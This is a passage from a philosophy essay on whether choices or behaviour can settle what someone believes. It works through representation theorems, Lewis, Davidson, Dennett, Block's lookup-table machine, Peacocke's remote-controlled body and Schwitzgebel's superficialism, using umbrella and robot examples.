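Here $f(s)$ is the outcome of act $f$ in state $s$, and $p$ and $u$ are the original credences and utilities. The new credences $q$ can be anything, as long as they aren't zero where $p$ isn't. The expression in square brackets is the new, state-dependent utility. Since $q(s)$ cancels out, the two sides are equal for every act.

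For example, if we replace Nora's credence of 0.3 with Vera's 0.05, outcomes in the rain have to count $0.3/0.05 = 6$ times as much, and outcomes in dry weather $0.7/0.95 \approx 0.74$ times as much.

| | Credence 0.3, fixed utilities | Credence 0.05, rescaled utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from leaving the umbrella | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.05 × 60 = 3 |
| Expected loss from carrying it | 2 | 0.05 × 12 + 0.95 × 1.47 = 2 |
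| Expected gain from the ticket | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.05 × 60 = 3 |

So Nora may think rain very unlikely, while money, comfort and the weight of an umbrella all matter to her about eight times ($6/0.74$) as much in wet weather as in dry. Savage's axioms don't exclude this. They require her to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, and multiplying all the utilities in a state by the same positive number doesn't change their order. His theorem yields a single set of credences only because it gives each outcome the same utility in every state.

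Watching how Nora responds to new evidence doesn't help either. Suppose she thinks a forecaster predicts rain on 80 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry ones, and he now predicts rain. A credence of 0.3 rises to about 0.63, and a credence of 0.05 rises to about 0.17. With the fixed utilities, leaving the umbrella now has an expected loss of 6.3 and carrying it a loss of 2. With the rescaled utilities, the losses are 10.4 and 3.3. Both are larger than with the fixed utilities by the same factor, about 1.65, and so is every other expected gain or loss. The two descriptions therefore still predict the same choices.

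Lyle Zynda found another kind of alternative, which leaves the utilities alone but changes the decision rule. As Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out, preferences that fit ordinary probabilities also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we simply assume that people maximise expected utility. In his example, we multiply each probability by 9 and add 1:

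$$c(E) = 9p(E) + 1 \qquad\qquad \text{value}(f) = \sum_E \big[c(E)\,u(f_E) - u(f_E)\big]$$

Here $E$ stands for each event in which the act has a single outcome, $f_E$. Nora's degree of belief in rain is now 3.7, so leaving the umbrella scores $3.7 \times (-10) + 10 = -27$. Carrying it has a utility of $-2$ whether or not it rains, and her degree of belief in a certainty is 10, so carrying it scores $10 \times (-2) + 2 = -18$. Both scores are nine times the old expected utilities, so she makes the same choices. But her degrees of belief in rain and in no rain are 3.7 and 7.3, which add up to 11 instead of 10, so they can't be probabilities on any scale.

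*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, an undated draft, argues that Zynda has only changed the notation. We could measure lengths on a scale where a stick of $n$ metres has the number $10^n$. To find the length of two sticks laid end to end, we would then multiply their numbers instead of adding them, but the sticks' actual lengths would not change. Similarly, each of Zynda's numbers corresponds to exactly one probability, and his rule makes up for the change of scale. Nora's rescaled utilities are not just a change of scale, because that would give each old utility a single new number, whereas a ten-pound note that had one utility before now has two, depending on the weather. On this account, we have described a woman with different beliefs and desires.

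That seems right, and it means that anyone who thinks credences are real states has to rule out a rival description. Zynda suggested counting as real only what all the alternative measures have in common, which he took to be the order of a person's degrees of belief. But if utilities can depend on the state of the world, even the order can differ between measures. Nora's credence that two coins will both land heads is 0.25. If her credence in rain is 0.3, she thinks rain is more likely than two heads, and if it is 0.05, she thinks rain is less likely. Someone who regards credences as a mere summary of preferences can say that neither description is better, but they then have to accept that 0.05 is as good an answer as 0.3 to how strongly Nora expects rain.

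### Lewis on fit and humanity

The American philosopher David Lewis asked what would settle someone's beliefs and desires if we knew much more than their choices. Suppose we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including his surroundings, his history and what he would do in other circumstances. We have to work out what he thinks and what his words mean from these facts alone. Lewis called this the problem of radical interpretation.

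Lewis's solution is spread over about a dozen articles and many letters, and *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott, 2023) reconstructs it from them. He thought that beliefs and desires are inner states, and that the causal role they typically play makes them beliefs and desires. We use contents to label these states, much as we use numbers to label temperatures. Two sets of principles specify which label belongs to which state.

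The *principles of fit* connect a state's content with its causes and effects. For example, an intention to raise one's hand should typically make the hand go up. On Lewis's simplified principle for beliefs and desires together, we can assign credences $P$ and utilities $U$ to a state only if, for any evidence $e$, people in that state who received $e$ would do whatever maximises expected utility according to $U$ and their updated credences, $P(\cdot \mid e)$. This covers behaviour that may never occur. Part of what it is for Karl to fear clowns is that he would run away from someone with a red nose and silly shoes, even if he never meets such a person.

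Lewis expected the principles of fit to leave many possible assignments, so he added *principles of humanity*, which favour attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived Karl's life. They count against giving him a basic craving for a saucer of mud, or expectations that no sensible person would start with. They also count against bizarrely complicated contents, such as a basic desire for a long life unless he was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life of an even number of weeks. Lewis didn't require Karl to be perfectly rational, because in everyday psychology we expect people to make mistakes.

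Fit alone can't tell us whether Nora's credence in rain is 0.3 or 0.05, since either way she would make the same choices whatever evidence she received. We can use the principles of humanity to choose between them. If it has rained on about three mornings in ten since she moved to the town, 0.3 is the reasonable credence. If her credence were 0.05, a ten-pound note would have to matter to her about eight times as much in wet weather as in dry, and it is hard to see why it should. The principles couldn't exclude a credence of 0.29, though, because the difference in how much the money mattered would be too slight to seem odd. This may not matter, as Lewis himself thought exact numbers unrealistic for ordinary people.

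### Davidson on charity

Davidson wanted to interpret what people say at the same time as what they believe. *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* (Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, 2021) describes his method in two stages. The interpreter first asks a speaker, Karl, to choose between sentences of his own language, which she doesn't understand, and observes which ones he would rather have true. From patterns in his choices, she can work out which expression means "not both", and then identify "and", "or" and the other words of basic logic. She then uses Jeffrey's decision theory to work out which sentences Karl believes to be true.

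In the second stage she applies a principle of charity, choosing meanings that make as many of those sentences true as possible. If Karl accepts a sentence on wet days and rejects it on dry ones, "It is raining" is a more charitable translation than "It is Tuesday".

Davidson accepted that several interpretations might pass this test equally well. He thought the differences were harmless, like the difference between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The comparison fits Zynda's example, where we can convert each number on one scale into a number on the other, but not Nora's case, because no conversion makes "rain is more likely than two heads" and "rain is less likely than two heads" mean the same thing.

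### The trilemma

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson believe that there is normally a fact about what someone thinks, and they doubt that an interpreter could work it out from physical facts. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If the physical facts settle what Karl believes, an ideal interpreter who knew them, and knew the right principles of interpretation, could work out his beliefs.
2. The most promising way for her to do so is to find his preferences from his choices, and then find his credences from his preferences with the help of a representation theorem.
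3. Every existing theorem has at least one of three faults. It leaves several conflicting sets of credences, or it requires preferences that ordinary people don't have, or it requires information about Karl's mind that the physical facts don't supply.
4. Any of these faults would prevent the interpreter from working out what an ordinary person believes.

So existing decision theory doesn't show that the physical facts settle what Karl believes.

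The third premise needs the most argument. Preferences fix only the product of a proposition's probability and its value, so Jeffrey's theorem has the fault of *underdetermination*. Suppose Karl considers two pieces of good news. The first is that it will snow in London this December and he will have a successful career. The second is that it will snow in Copenhagen this December and he will have a successful career.

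| | Credence | Value | Product | Rival credence | Rival value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London and career | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Copenhagen and career | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 1.33 | 0.5 |

To get the rival numbers, we multiply each credence by $1 + V/4$, where $V$ is the proposition's original value, and divide $V$ by the same factor. If we do this for every proposition Karl considers, the new credences still obey the laws of probability and his preferences stay the same, as long as every original value is above −4. But he thinks the news about Copenhagen is more likely than the news about London in the original version, and less likely in the rival version. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find it plausible that there is a fact about which he believes more strongly, and we can't determine it from Jeffrey's theory.

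Savage's theorem produces a single set of credences, but it does not apply to ordinary people. For it to apply to Karl, he would need preferences about acts that have the same outcome in every possible state. A later version needs only two such acts, but even one is hard to imagine, because it would have to give Karl the same outcome whether a meteorite kills everyone soon or humanity lasts another 200,000 years.

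Other theorists add something to Jeffrey's theory that prevents us from inferring the credences from behaviour. James Joyce adds a ranking of propositions by how confident Karl is in them, which his preferences don't determine. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. For example, Karl might rather learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken than that there will be beer if dinner is beef. We can offer him chicken with wine or beef with beer, but no choice between meals would show how he ranks the two conditionals.

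### Elliott's defence of Lewis

Elliott thinks this argument misses Lewis, and replies in effect:

1. The trilemma refutes Lewis only if, on his theory, Karl's preferences alone have to determine his beliefs.
2. Lewis's theory also uses the way Karl's inner states respond to evidence, the role those states play in people generally, and the principles of humanity.
3. With these further constraints, Karl's preferences don't have to satisfy the axioms of any representation theorem, and we don't have to be able to read them off his choices.

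The trilemma therefore doesn't refute Lewis.

Elliott also doubts that choices reveal preferences. In his example, Karl is cycling down a two-lane path and another cyclist is coming towards him in the same lane. Karl would rather change lanes than keep going and let the other cyclist go round him, and he would rather keep going than stop. If we test the second preference by blocking the other lane so that Karl can't change lanes, the other cyclist can't go round him either, and Karl will stop. His choice doesn't reveal his actual preference, because blocking the lane has changed what he believes about the situation.

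Lewis allowed that Karl might believe himself a fool and want to be famous even if the best interpretation of Karl alone gave him neither attitude. Karl would have both if he were in the inner states that play the roles of that belief and that desire in most people. If Lewis is right, and Elliott reads him correctly, Karl's own behaviour and all his dispositions don't settle what he believes, though the physical facts about him and other people might.

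Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also object that we can't apply charity without already knowing what evidence Karl has and what he believed before he got it. Elliott answers that we can work out his evidence, beliefs and desires together, since each constrains the others. This removes the circularity, but like a set of simultaneous equations, the constraints can have many solutions. Elliott shows that the trilemma doesn't refute Lewis, but doesn't show that fit and humanity leave only one interpretation. Lewis never stated the principles of humanity fully enough for anyone to check whether they do. He thought that if too many interpretations remained, we wouldn't yet have found all the constraints. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson consider it foolhardy to count on finding them.

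### Dennett and Bennett

Dennett doesn't share the assumption that there must be a fact about which snowfall Karl thinks likelier. In *Real Patterns* he allows that two interpreters might attribute different beliefs to the same person, and even make different predictions, with no deeper fact about which of them is right. Suppose both forecast what Karl will do in the same hundred cases. They are both right in 85 and both wrong in 5. They disagree about the other 10, and each is right in 5 of those, so each has a success rate of 90 per cent.

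On Dennett's view, some interpretations are still better than others. It is an objective fact that both interpreters succeed so often, and that almost anyone who attributed beliefs at random would do far worse. Whether a third interpretation would beat them both is also an objective matter. If one interpreter were always right about Karl's work and the other about his family, we could combine their methods and get 95 forecasts right. Dennett would say that nothing more could settle which interpretation is right, but only if their mistakes showed no such pattern.

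The two descriptions of Nora are harder for Dennett, because they predict the same choices in every case. If her beliefs are those in the most predictive interpretation, 0.3 and 0.05 are tied. He could break the tie with his rule that we should attribute the beliefs someone ought to have, which serves much the same purpose as Lewis's principles of humanity. He could also point out that the rescaled description is longer, since it needs an extra number for each kind of weather. Both replies favour 0.3, but neither relies on predictive success alone.

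Bennett, who broadly agrees with Dennett, criticises the standard itself. His test is whether a belief unifies episodes that have no mechanism in common. By this test, "its metal strip has bent" is a better account of a thermostat's behaviour than "it believes the room is cold", even if both predict that behaviour equally well. The test is better for deciding whether a system has beliefs than for deciding which beliefs it has. It can't settle Nora's credence, because 0.3 with fixed utilities and 0.05 with rescaled ones unify exactly the same choices.

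### A committed planner or a costly calculation

The same difficulty arises for intentions. Suppose a delivery robot has to get from a depot to a hospital, and the north road and the south road both take 30 minutes. The robot sets off along the north road and stays on it. This is weak evidence that it has committed to a route, because a robot that replanned at every junction would also stay on the north road. After five minutes, carrying on would take another 25 minutes and turning back would take 35.

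Signs along the way offer better evidence, because the robot can learn about possible short cuts from them. We can compare three designs. The planner has settled on the north road and habitually reconsiders only if a sign suggests a saving of more than 3 minutes. The slow calculator has no such habit, but it needs 3 minutes to search its map. At each junction it estimates whether a search would save more time than it takes, and if not, it repeats its last answer. The instant calculator searches its map at every junction without losing time.

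| Change of circumstances | Planner | Costly calculator | Free calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sign suggests a saving of 10 minutes | leaves the road | leaves the road | leaves the road |
| A sign suggests a saving of 2 minutes | keeps going | keeps going | leaves the road |
| Someone carries it back to the depot | goes north again | goes north again | may go either way |
| A new processor cuts a search to one second, and a sign suggests a saving of 2 minutes | keeps going | leaves the road | leaves the road |

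Only the new processor distinguishes the planner from the calculator that takes thinking time into account. When thinking takes less time, the calculator no longer gains anything by keeping to a slower route, while the planner keeps its old habit until something changes it. The test would fail if the planner's designers had tied its habit to the length of a search, because the planner would then also start reconsidering for smaller savings as soon as the new processor was installed.

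We can say when no test of this kind would work. Let $h$ be everything that has happened to a robot so far, $g(h)$ the time it expects to save by searching, and $k(h)$ the time a search would take. The costly calculator searches whenever

$$g(h) > k(h)$$

If the planner reconsiders after the same histories as the other robot, and both reach the same answer whenever they reconsider, they will take the same turn at every junction, whatever we change.

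If we are free to choose how much effort thinking takes, we can match any planner this way. We only have to suppose that thinking takes a lot of effort whenever the planner would keep going, and little whenever it would reconsider. This is the same trick as rescaling Nora's utilities. An explanation based on the effort of thinking is therefore worth little unless we can measure that effort separately, for instance in seconds or in battery power. Measuring it might also reveal a difference that doesn't show in the route, since the calculator has to make an estimate at every junction and the planner doesn't.

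Even if the calculator's behaviour matched the planner's perfectly, it might not be a real alternative to a system with intentions. Because searching takes time, the calculator has to store its last answer and act on it until another search seems worthwhile. If the stored answer affects only the next turning, we can tell the robots apart by offering both a parcel for an address on the south road. The planner refuses because the parcel conflicts with its route, whereas the calculator may accept it and discover the conflict later. But if the calculator also refuses the parcel, and books a charging point on the north road, its stored answer does what Bratman says intentions do. The robot would then have something like an intention because thinking takes time, and Bratman himself argued that agents need plans partly for this reason.

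## Whether predictive success is enough for belief

Even if an observer had a way to choose between rival interpretations and could say exactly how strongly Nora expects rain, a representationalist could still ask whether being predictable in this way makes Nora a believer or is only a sign that she is one. Dennett thinks it makes her one. Two imaginary machines seem to be counterexamples to his view, and our verdict on them depends partly on how strong the case is for locating beliefs inside the head.

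### Fodor's case for inner representations

Fodor (1980), in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, identified a mental state by a mental representation and the person's relation to it. Someone who believes it will rain and someone who hopes it will rain have the same representation, roughly an inner sentence meaning "It will rain", but it plays a different part in each person's thinking.

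Like Davidson, Fodor took the "because" in everyday explanations to introduce a cause. If Nora's belief that it will rain helps to cause her to take her umbrella, it has to be something in her that can affect what she does. Its effects also have to suit its content, so that expecting rain leads her to take an umbrella and expecting sun leads her to take sunglasses. Computers show how a physical thing could have effects that suit its content. A program that searches a file for the word "rain" responds only to the word's form, but if the program is well designed, what it does next will suit the word's meaning.

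Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, points out that "because" doesn't always introduce a separate inner cause. We also say that a glass broke because it was fragile, and being fragile just means breaking easily. This weakens the appeal to ordinary language. But something about the structure of the glass makes it fragile, and Fodor can ask what in Nora corresponds to that structure.

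His argument from systematicity starts from the fact that anyone who can think that Anna loves Ben can also think that Ben loves Anna. If the first thought is built from representations of Anna, Ben and loving, someone who can have it already has all the parts of the second. If each thought were a single unstructured state, we would expect to meet people who could think one and not the other, just as a tourist who has memorised whole sentences from a phrasebook may know how to say "The doctor is looking for the nurse" but not "The nurse is looking for the doctor".

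Talking about people's beliefs also helps us predict what they will do. The Earthling who overheard Mrs Gardner's telephone call, for example, predicted the car, the two people and the bottle of wine. For Fodor, the best explanation of this success is that people really have the states we attribute to them and that these states cause what they do. According to the review *Jerry Fodor's Psychosemantics*, his 1987 book was meant to show that we have no decisive reason to doubt that very many explanations of behaviour in terms of such states are literally true. He thought that losing these explanations would be an intellectual catastrophe.

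Gall (2014), in *Commonsense Psychology*, treats Fodor's book as the classic statement of the view that propositional attitudes are states that cause actions, but denies that everyday psychology is a theory. Someone can throw a curveball without being able to explain how, and understanding other people may be a similar skill. If so, our success doesn't confirm a theory about inner states, since we weren't applying one. But a skill that works this well also needs explaining, so Fodor's question remains even if we stop calling everyday psychology a theory.

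These arguments make it likely that people have inner representations of some sort, as Dennett expected. But the arguments are about what explains human behaviour. Something else might behave as we do without such representations, and the arguments don't settle whether it would have beliefs.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Dennett's test has to count what a system *would* do as well as what it does. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, describes a walker who glimpses a rabbit in tall grass, shows no sign of noticing it, and has forgotten it by the end of the walk. For a moment she believed that there was a rabbit ahead. Someone who filmed the whole walk couldn't tell, but if she had met a rabbit hunter just after seeing it, she would have told him about it.

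Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that passes even this version. It holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have written a sensible reply to every possible opening remark, then to everything the person could type next, and so on to the end of the hour. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The remarks and replies form an enormous branching tree. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the matching branch and prints the stored reply.

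Suppose a user types that her cat died this morning, and the machine prints a few kind words. If she later asks what she told it about her cat, it will answer correctly, because whoever wrote that branch of the conversation knew what she had typed earlier. The machine never works out an answer. Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster, where "intelligence" means the capacity for thought, not being cleverer than average.

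As an objection to Dennett, the argument runs like this:

1. The intentional stance would predict the machine's replies as well as it predicts a person's.
2. If predictive success is enough for belief, the machine has beliefs.
3. The machine doesn't think, and so has no beliefs.

So predictive success isn't enough.

Block supports the third premise by arguing that the programmers deserve the credit for what the machine prints. If it makes a good pun, one of them thought of that pun for that very point in the conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Once we know his method, we stop admiring his chess. The pun is a better example than this imperfect comparison, because the grandmasters think about the game while it goes on, whereas the programmers finished their work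 before the conversation started.

A defender of Dennett could deny the premise and say the machine does believe the user's cat has died, because its place in the tree depends on what she typed and affects everything it will say about cats for the rest of the hour. Few people will find this convincing once they know how the machine works. Block admits that he can't say exactly what kind of inner processing thought requires, but he doesn't think he needs to, just as we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better one.

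His conclusion also allows for many ways to think. He imagines Martians who trade with us, contribute to our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds work very differently from ours. He thinks calling them unintelligent would be crude chauvinism. He claims only that at least one way of producing intelligent-looking behaviour doesn't count as intelligence.

Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine isn't intelligent, but argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. He compares it to a suitor who recites love poetry that a friend is whispering to him. The suitor does seem to be saying nothing of his own. But if the origin of the words is part of the behaviour, two systems could print the same words in every possible conversation and still behave differently. Dennett's observer couldn't detect that difference by making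 predictions, so Ben-Yami's defence of behaviour as the test of intelligence doesn't support predictive success as the test of belief.

### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Block's own figures show how big the machine would be. He supposes, arbitrarily, that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences. There would then be

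$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

possible conversations. The tree is smaller, because the programmers write only one reply to each remark, so it branches only at the user's fifty sentences. It would still have about $10^{750}$ branches by the end. The observable universe contains very roughly $10^{80}$ particles. If each could store one reply, there would be room for five exchanges, which take about $10^{75}$ replies, but not for six, which take $10^{90}$.

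Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. If having beliefs is the same as being predictable from the intentional stance, then nothing could be predictable in that way without having beliefs, whatever the laws of physics. Suppose every animal with a heart also has kidneys. A biologist could then safely infer kidneys from a heartbeat, but having a heart wouldn't be the same as having kidneys.

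Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, explain William Child's distinction between two kinds of interpretationist. A *constitutive* interpretationist thinks that having beliefs consists in being suitably interpretable, while a *non-constitutive* one claims only that the things that have beliefs are the same things that are suitably interpretable. If nobody could build the machine, that helps to defend the weaker claim about believers that can actually exist. But Dennett made the stronger claim, since he said that being predictable in this way is "all there is" to being a believer.

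Dennett could reply by returning to his comparison with Church, who replaced a vague idea with an exact one. A replacement doesn't have to fit every case we can imagine, as long as it is useful for the systems we will actually meet. Block considers a reply of this kind and says that nobody had given the slightest reason to think that defining intelligence by behaviour would help psychology. That complaint is fair to the definition Block was attacking, but less fair to Dennett, who at least tried to show how much the intentional stance predicts. But if Dennett gave this reply, he would be recommending a use for the word "belief" rather than telling us what we had been talking about all along.

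The impossibility of the lookup table also supports the point Dennett made with his improved thermostat, that versatile behaviour severely limits what can be inside a system. A table of answers for adding any two numbers of up to ten digits would have $10^{20}$ entries. A pocket-sized device can do the same work by storing the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. Similarly, anything of ordinary size that can converse for an hour has to break remarks into parts and reuse them in new combinations. If a real robot kept up such a conversation, we could be confident that it wasn't just looking up whole replies.

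This is a good reason to trust behaviour as evidence, but it also supports Fodor. A lookup table can handle both "Anna loves Ben" and "Ben loves Anna" only if somebody wrote an entry for each. A system that reuses its parts can handle the second if it can handle the first, as people can. Dennett can say that a system needs this inner organisation to behave like a believer, but that it isn't an extra requirement for belief. A representationalist will say that we trusted the behaviour only because it was a sign of the organisation.

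In another of Block's examples, which doesn't depend on a huge table, a computer calculates how every particle in your body would move and makes a robot do what you would do. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so a longer conversation doesn't need a bigger machine. Block thinks that when you would be doing philosophy, the computer is only calculating trajectories. He also describes a version that simulates your neurons. His verdict is much less convincing here than for the lookup table, because the simulation would contain something corresponding to every part of your brain that affects what you say. A defender of Dennett could reasonably answer that this robot has beliefs.

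### A body run from Mars

In 1983 Christopher Peacocke described a human body with no brain. A computer on Mars controls it by radio, using a vast but finite stored list of instructions that specify what a typical human would do given each possible history and stimulus. The Body, as Peacocke calls it, would act like a human being in any circumstances. He concluded that it is only "a Martian marionette" and has no propositional attitudes.

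The example extends Block's point from conversation to everything a person does. It also adds control from outside, which makes the verdict feel more obvious than it is. Byrne points out that we could shrink the computer and put it inside the Body's skull, and that this shouldn't affect whether the Body thinks. Distance alone doesn't matter in other cases either. A woman wouldn't stop having beliefs if surgeons moved her brain to a laboratory and connected it to her body by radio.

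Perhaps the Martians matter because they are using the Body for their own ends. But then an interpreter would have to find out whether the Martians think before she could decide about the Body. The Martians might be controlled by Venusians, who might in turn be controlled from Pluto. Byrne argues that if this went on forever, the interpreter could never reach a final opinion. He thinks we can leave the Martians out of the story, which leaves another lookup table.

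Byrne considers Peacocke's verdict that the Body has no beliefs debatable, so he thinks a defender of interpretationism can simply reject it. He also suggests a less drastic reply, that the interpreter could be told certain facts about a system's insides and withdraw her attributions if, say, it turned out to be a hollow shell. Interpretationism doesn't have to be behaviourism. But an interpreter who uses such facts is no longer relying only on how well her predictions turn out.

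### Pure and supplemented interpretationism

Child also distinguished *pure* interpretationism, on which being interpretable as having a belief is enough for having it, from *supplemented* interpretationism, on which it is enough only if certain background conditions hold. An electrician once gave Dennett useful advice about protecting a water pump by telling him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. A very pure interpretationist might have to say that lightning has wants and can make mistakes.

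Few people would accept that, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe Dennett's view as a supplemented one. On their reading, interpretability is enough only when attributing beliefs explains a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. This is one of several conditions that someone could add:

| Added condition | What it is meant to exclude | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
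| Attributing beliefs explains the system better than its physics or design does | Lightning, thermometers | We need a standard for "better" that doesn't depend on what the observer happens to know |
| The system doesn't work by looking up whole replies | Block's machine, Peacocke's Body | What is inside a system now helps to decide whether it has beliefs |
| No thinking being controls it from outside | The Body, while the Martians control it | We have to know who else thinks before we can apply the test |
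| The system has conscious experiences | Any unconscious machine | Successful predictions can't show that the condition holds |

The condition about explanation doesn't obviously exclude Block's machine. An engineer could predict every reply by consulting the tree, but the tree has about $10^{750}$ branches. The description "It talks like Aunt Bertha, who thinks her nephew is wasting her time" is one short sentence, and Dennett's standard for real patterns strongly favours it.

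We can exclude the machine because of its inner workings only if we can say what is wrong with them. Block discusses the proposal that an intelligent system must prevent explosive growth in the amount it has to search. If this means delaying the growth for long enough, some version of his machine might qualify, such as one with a limited vocabulary and a few tricks for changing the subject. If it means avoiding the growth altogether, humans may fail, because our own methods may also work only up to a point. Block adds that anyone who accepts such a condition has conceded his main claim, that thought depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

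An interpretationist could concede that and still say that the best interpretation settles *which* beliefs a system has, while a condition on its internal workings settles *whether* it has any. That seems sensible. But the reason for the condition can't be that it improves our predictions, because Block designed the machine so that it wouldn't.

### Belief on the surface

Schwitzgebel tries to avoid both a purely predictive test and a requirement about the machinery. He defends *superficialism*, the view that whether something has a belief depends entirely on facts at its surface. Views differ over what counts as the surface. If it includes only actual and potential behaviour, then a figure of solid balsa wood that always acted like someone who thinks plaid dungarees are hideous would really think so. (Schwitzgebel presumes that no such figure is physically possible.)

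His own version counts conscious experience as part of the surface too. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them, and to think less of a friend's taste if she wears them. A believer needn't do all of this every time. She may, for example, keep quiet to spare her friend's feelings. Brain states and the low-level design of the mind matter only because they sustain this pattern of dispositions.

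Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but we wouldn't call her less of an extravert if her brain turned out to be unusual. He also imagines a creature that is as much like us inside as possible but has no tendency to avoid, criticise or dislike the dungarees. It seems wrong to say that this creature thinks they are hideous.

Schwitzgebel also has a practical argument. Suppose Trina believes that the dungarees are hideous, and Jordan has all the same reactions but a very different inner design. If we said that Jordan only "schmelieves" it, we would soon want a third word for what the two have in common. That word would be more useful than the other two, because we could use it to decide what not to buy them for their birthdays. Schwitzgebel concludes that what they have in common is what we meant, or should have meant, by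 "believe".

This view treats Block's machine differently. Schwitzgebel's surface also includes dispositions to draw conclusions, but he explains these in terms of behaviour and experience. The machine might have the behavioural part, since its place in the tree changes what it would say next. If it isn't a full believer, that must be because it has no experiences. Schwitzgebel says something with no experiences could at best be an in-between case, sharing an important part of what believers have but lacking another.

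Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that if advanced aliens contacted us, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs without knowing whether they were conscious. Calling experience superficial is also odd, since it is often harder to observe than the machinery. Schwitzgebel's practical argument shows that we want to know what our friends feel as well as what they will do. But it doesn't clearly show that a thing without feelings has no beliefs, because sometimes we only want to know what it will do. For such cases he offers "belief*", which is belief without any commitment to consciousness. If someone moves the pills while a nursing robot is out of the room, and the robot then looks for them in the old drawer, it believes* that they are there. He expects people to drop the asterisk in speech and just say "believes".

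A requirement that doesn't concern behaviour can go wrong too. In a summary of his paper *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, from April 2026, Shea considers what it takes for an AI system to be an agent. On an account like Dennett's, a system's goals have to be fairly coherent, because we attribute them by finding a pattern in what it does. But if goals are real inner representations, nothing guarantees that they fit together.

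Suppose a warehouse robot has one component that represents a box as belonging on a shelf and another that represents it as belonging in a van. Each is good at working out how to get the box there. They take turns controlling the arm, so the robot carries the box back and forth all night. A representationalist can find two goals inside the robot, but anyone who predicts that it will achieve either one will be wrong. Shea argues that accounts of agency based on inner representations have to add some mechanism for unity of purpose. People have such mechanisms, though imperfect ones. Someone who wants to eat everything at a buffet and also wants her friends' respect has to weigh the two fairly consistently, or she will undo what she has just achieved.

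Shea treats unity of purpose as a matter of degree, and thinks that systems need more of it as their ways of pursuing goals become more complicated. He is writing about agency rather than belief, and he doesn't take sides on whether representations are real. Still, his argument is a problem for anyone who hoped that examining a system's internal parts would let them ignore its patterns of behaviour, because the robot has the right kinds of parts but lacks a coherence much like the one Dennett's observer would look for in its behaviour.

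### If it isn't true, why does it work?

Dennett imagines discovering that astrology did predict some people's lives. We could learn *how* the method worked by reading astrologers' books, but we would also want to know *why* it worked, and the astrologers might have no idea. Critics likewise ask why the intentional stance works if it isn't true. Dennett thinks attributions of belief are often true, but he still has to explain why the stance works. If having beliefs is being predictable from the stance, then saying that the stance works on Nora because she has beliefs adds little to saying that it works on her.

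Dennett's answer appeals again to natural selection, and to design, since both tend to produce systems that do what they ought to. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, doubt that this helps him, because evolution can preserve useless traits and may not always favour true beliefs. They also argue that selection can't favour creatures for believing truths unless the creatures really do believe them, just as unicorns' horns can't have evolved for a purpose if there have never been any unicorns.

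The unicorn argument works against the view that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs. Fodor and Lepore attribute this view to Dennett, partly because of a passage describing what he saw as an emerging consensus. The argument is weaker against the milder realism of *Real Patterns*, because natural selection can favour a real pattern in behaviour, such as a mouse's habit of avoiding cats.

Fodor and Lepore also consider the reply that beliefs are mostly true by definition. They imagine "shmeliefs", which are just like beliefs except that they aren't mostly true by definition. Evolution could still make shmeliefs mostly true, and then we could hardly tell them from beliefs. So even if the definition is correct, it doesn't explain why our predictions succeed. The history of selection might explain it, but that history is an empirical matter for each species. Schwitzgebel uses almost the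 same word to argue that inner differences don't matter.

Fodor's inner representations help explain how a creature manages to behave sensibly, which evolution does not. Suppose Nora hears on the radio that the rain has moved north. She puts the umbrella back, hangs out the washing, and tells her neighbour not to bother with a coat. It is useful for these actions to change together, which may be why evolution favoured minds in which they do. If they all depend on one representation of the weather, that also explains how one report changed them all. The two explanations are compatible, and in people both are probably correct.

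But we can't infer inner representations from predictive success alone. The stance works to some extent on lightning, which neither evolved nor represents anything. It would work very well on Block's machine, because the programmers had been extraordinarily thorough. Fodor's argument is stronger when it starts from how people succeed, such as by dealing sensibly with combinations of ideas they have never met.

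Michael (2015), in *The intentional stance and cultural learning*, proposes that people become predictable partly by interpreting one another. Young children use the stance to learn from the adults around them, and so come to resemble those adults. This makes the children easier for others to interpret. For example, a girl sees people in line outside a bakery and works out that they want bread and think waiting is the way to get it. She learns to wait in line herself, and strangers can then predict what she will do when she wants bread.

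On Michael's account, the intentional stance can be reliable even if our descriptions of beliefs are not true of inner states. He adds that the word "belief" might still refer to something in the brain, because the practice of interpretation helps shape the processes that produce behaviour. People once referred to stars while having false ideas of what they were. If "belief" works like that, Fodor could be right that the word picks out inner causes but wrong that it describes them accurately.

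Michael offers this as only part of the explanation, and it can't be all of it. A child has to interpret adults with some success before she can learn much from them this way, and the stance also works on wild animals that have never learned from us. The explanation is more promising for customs such as waiting in line, or for knowing what someone means by looking at her watch. If Michael is right, we should be better at predicting people who learned from adults like those who taught us than equally rational people who grew up somewhere else.

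## Applying the frameworks to language models

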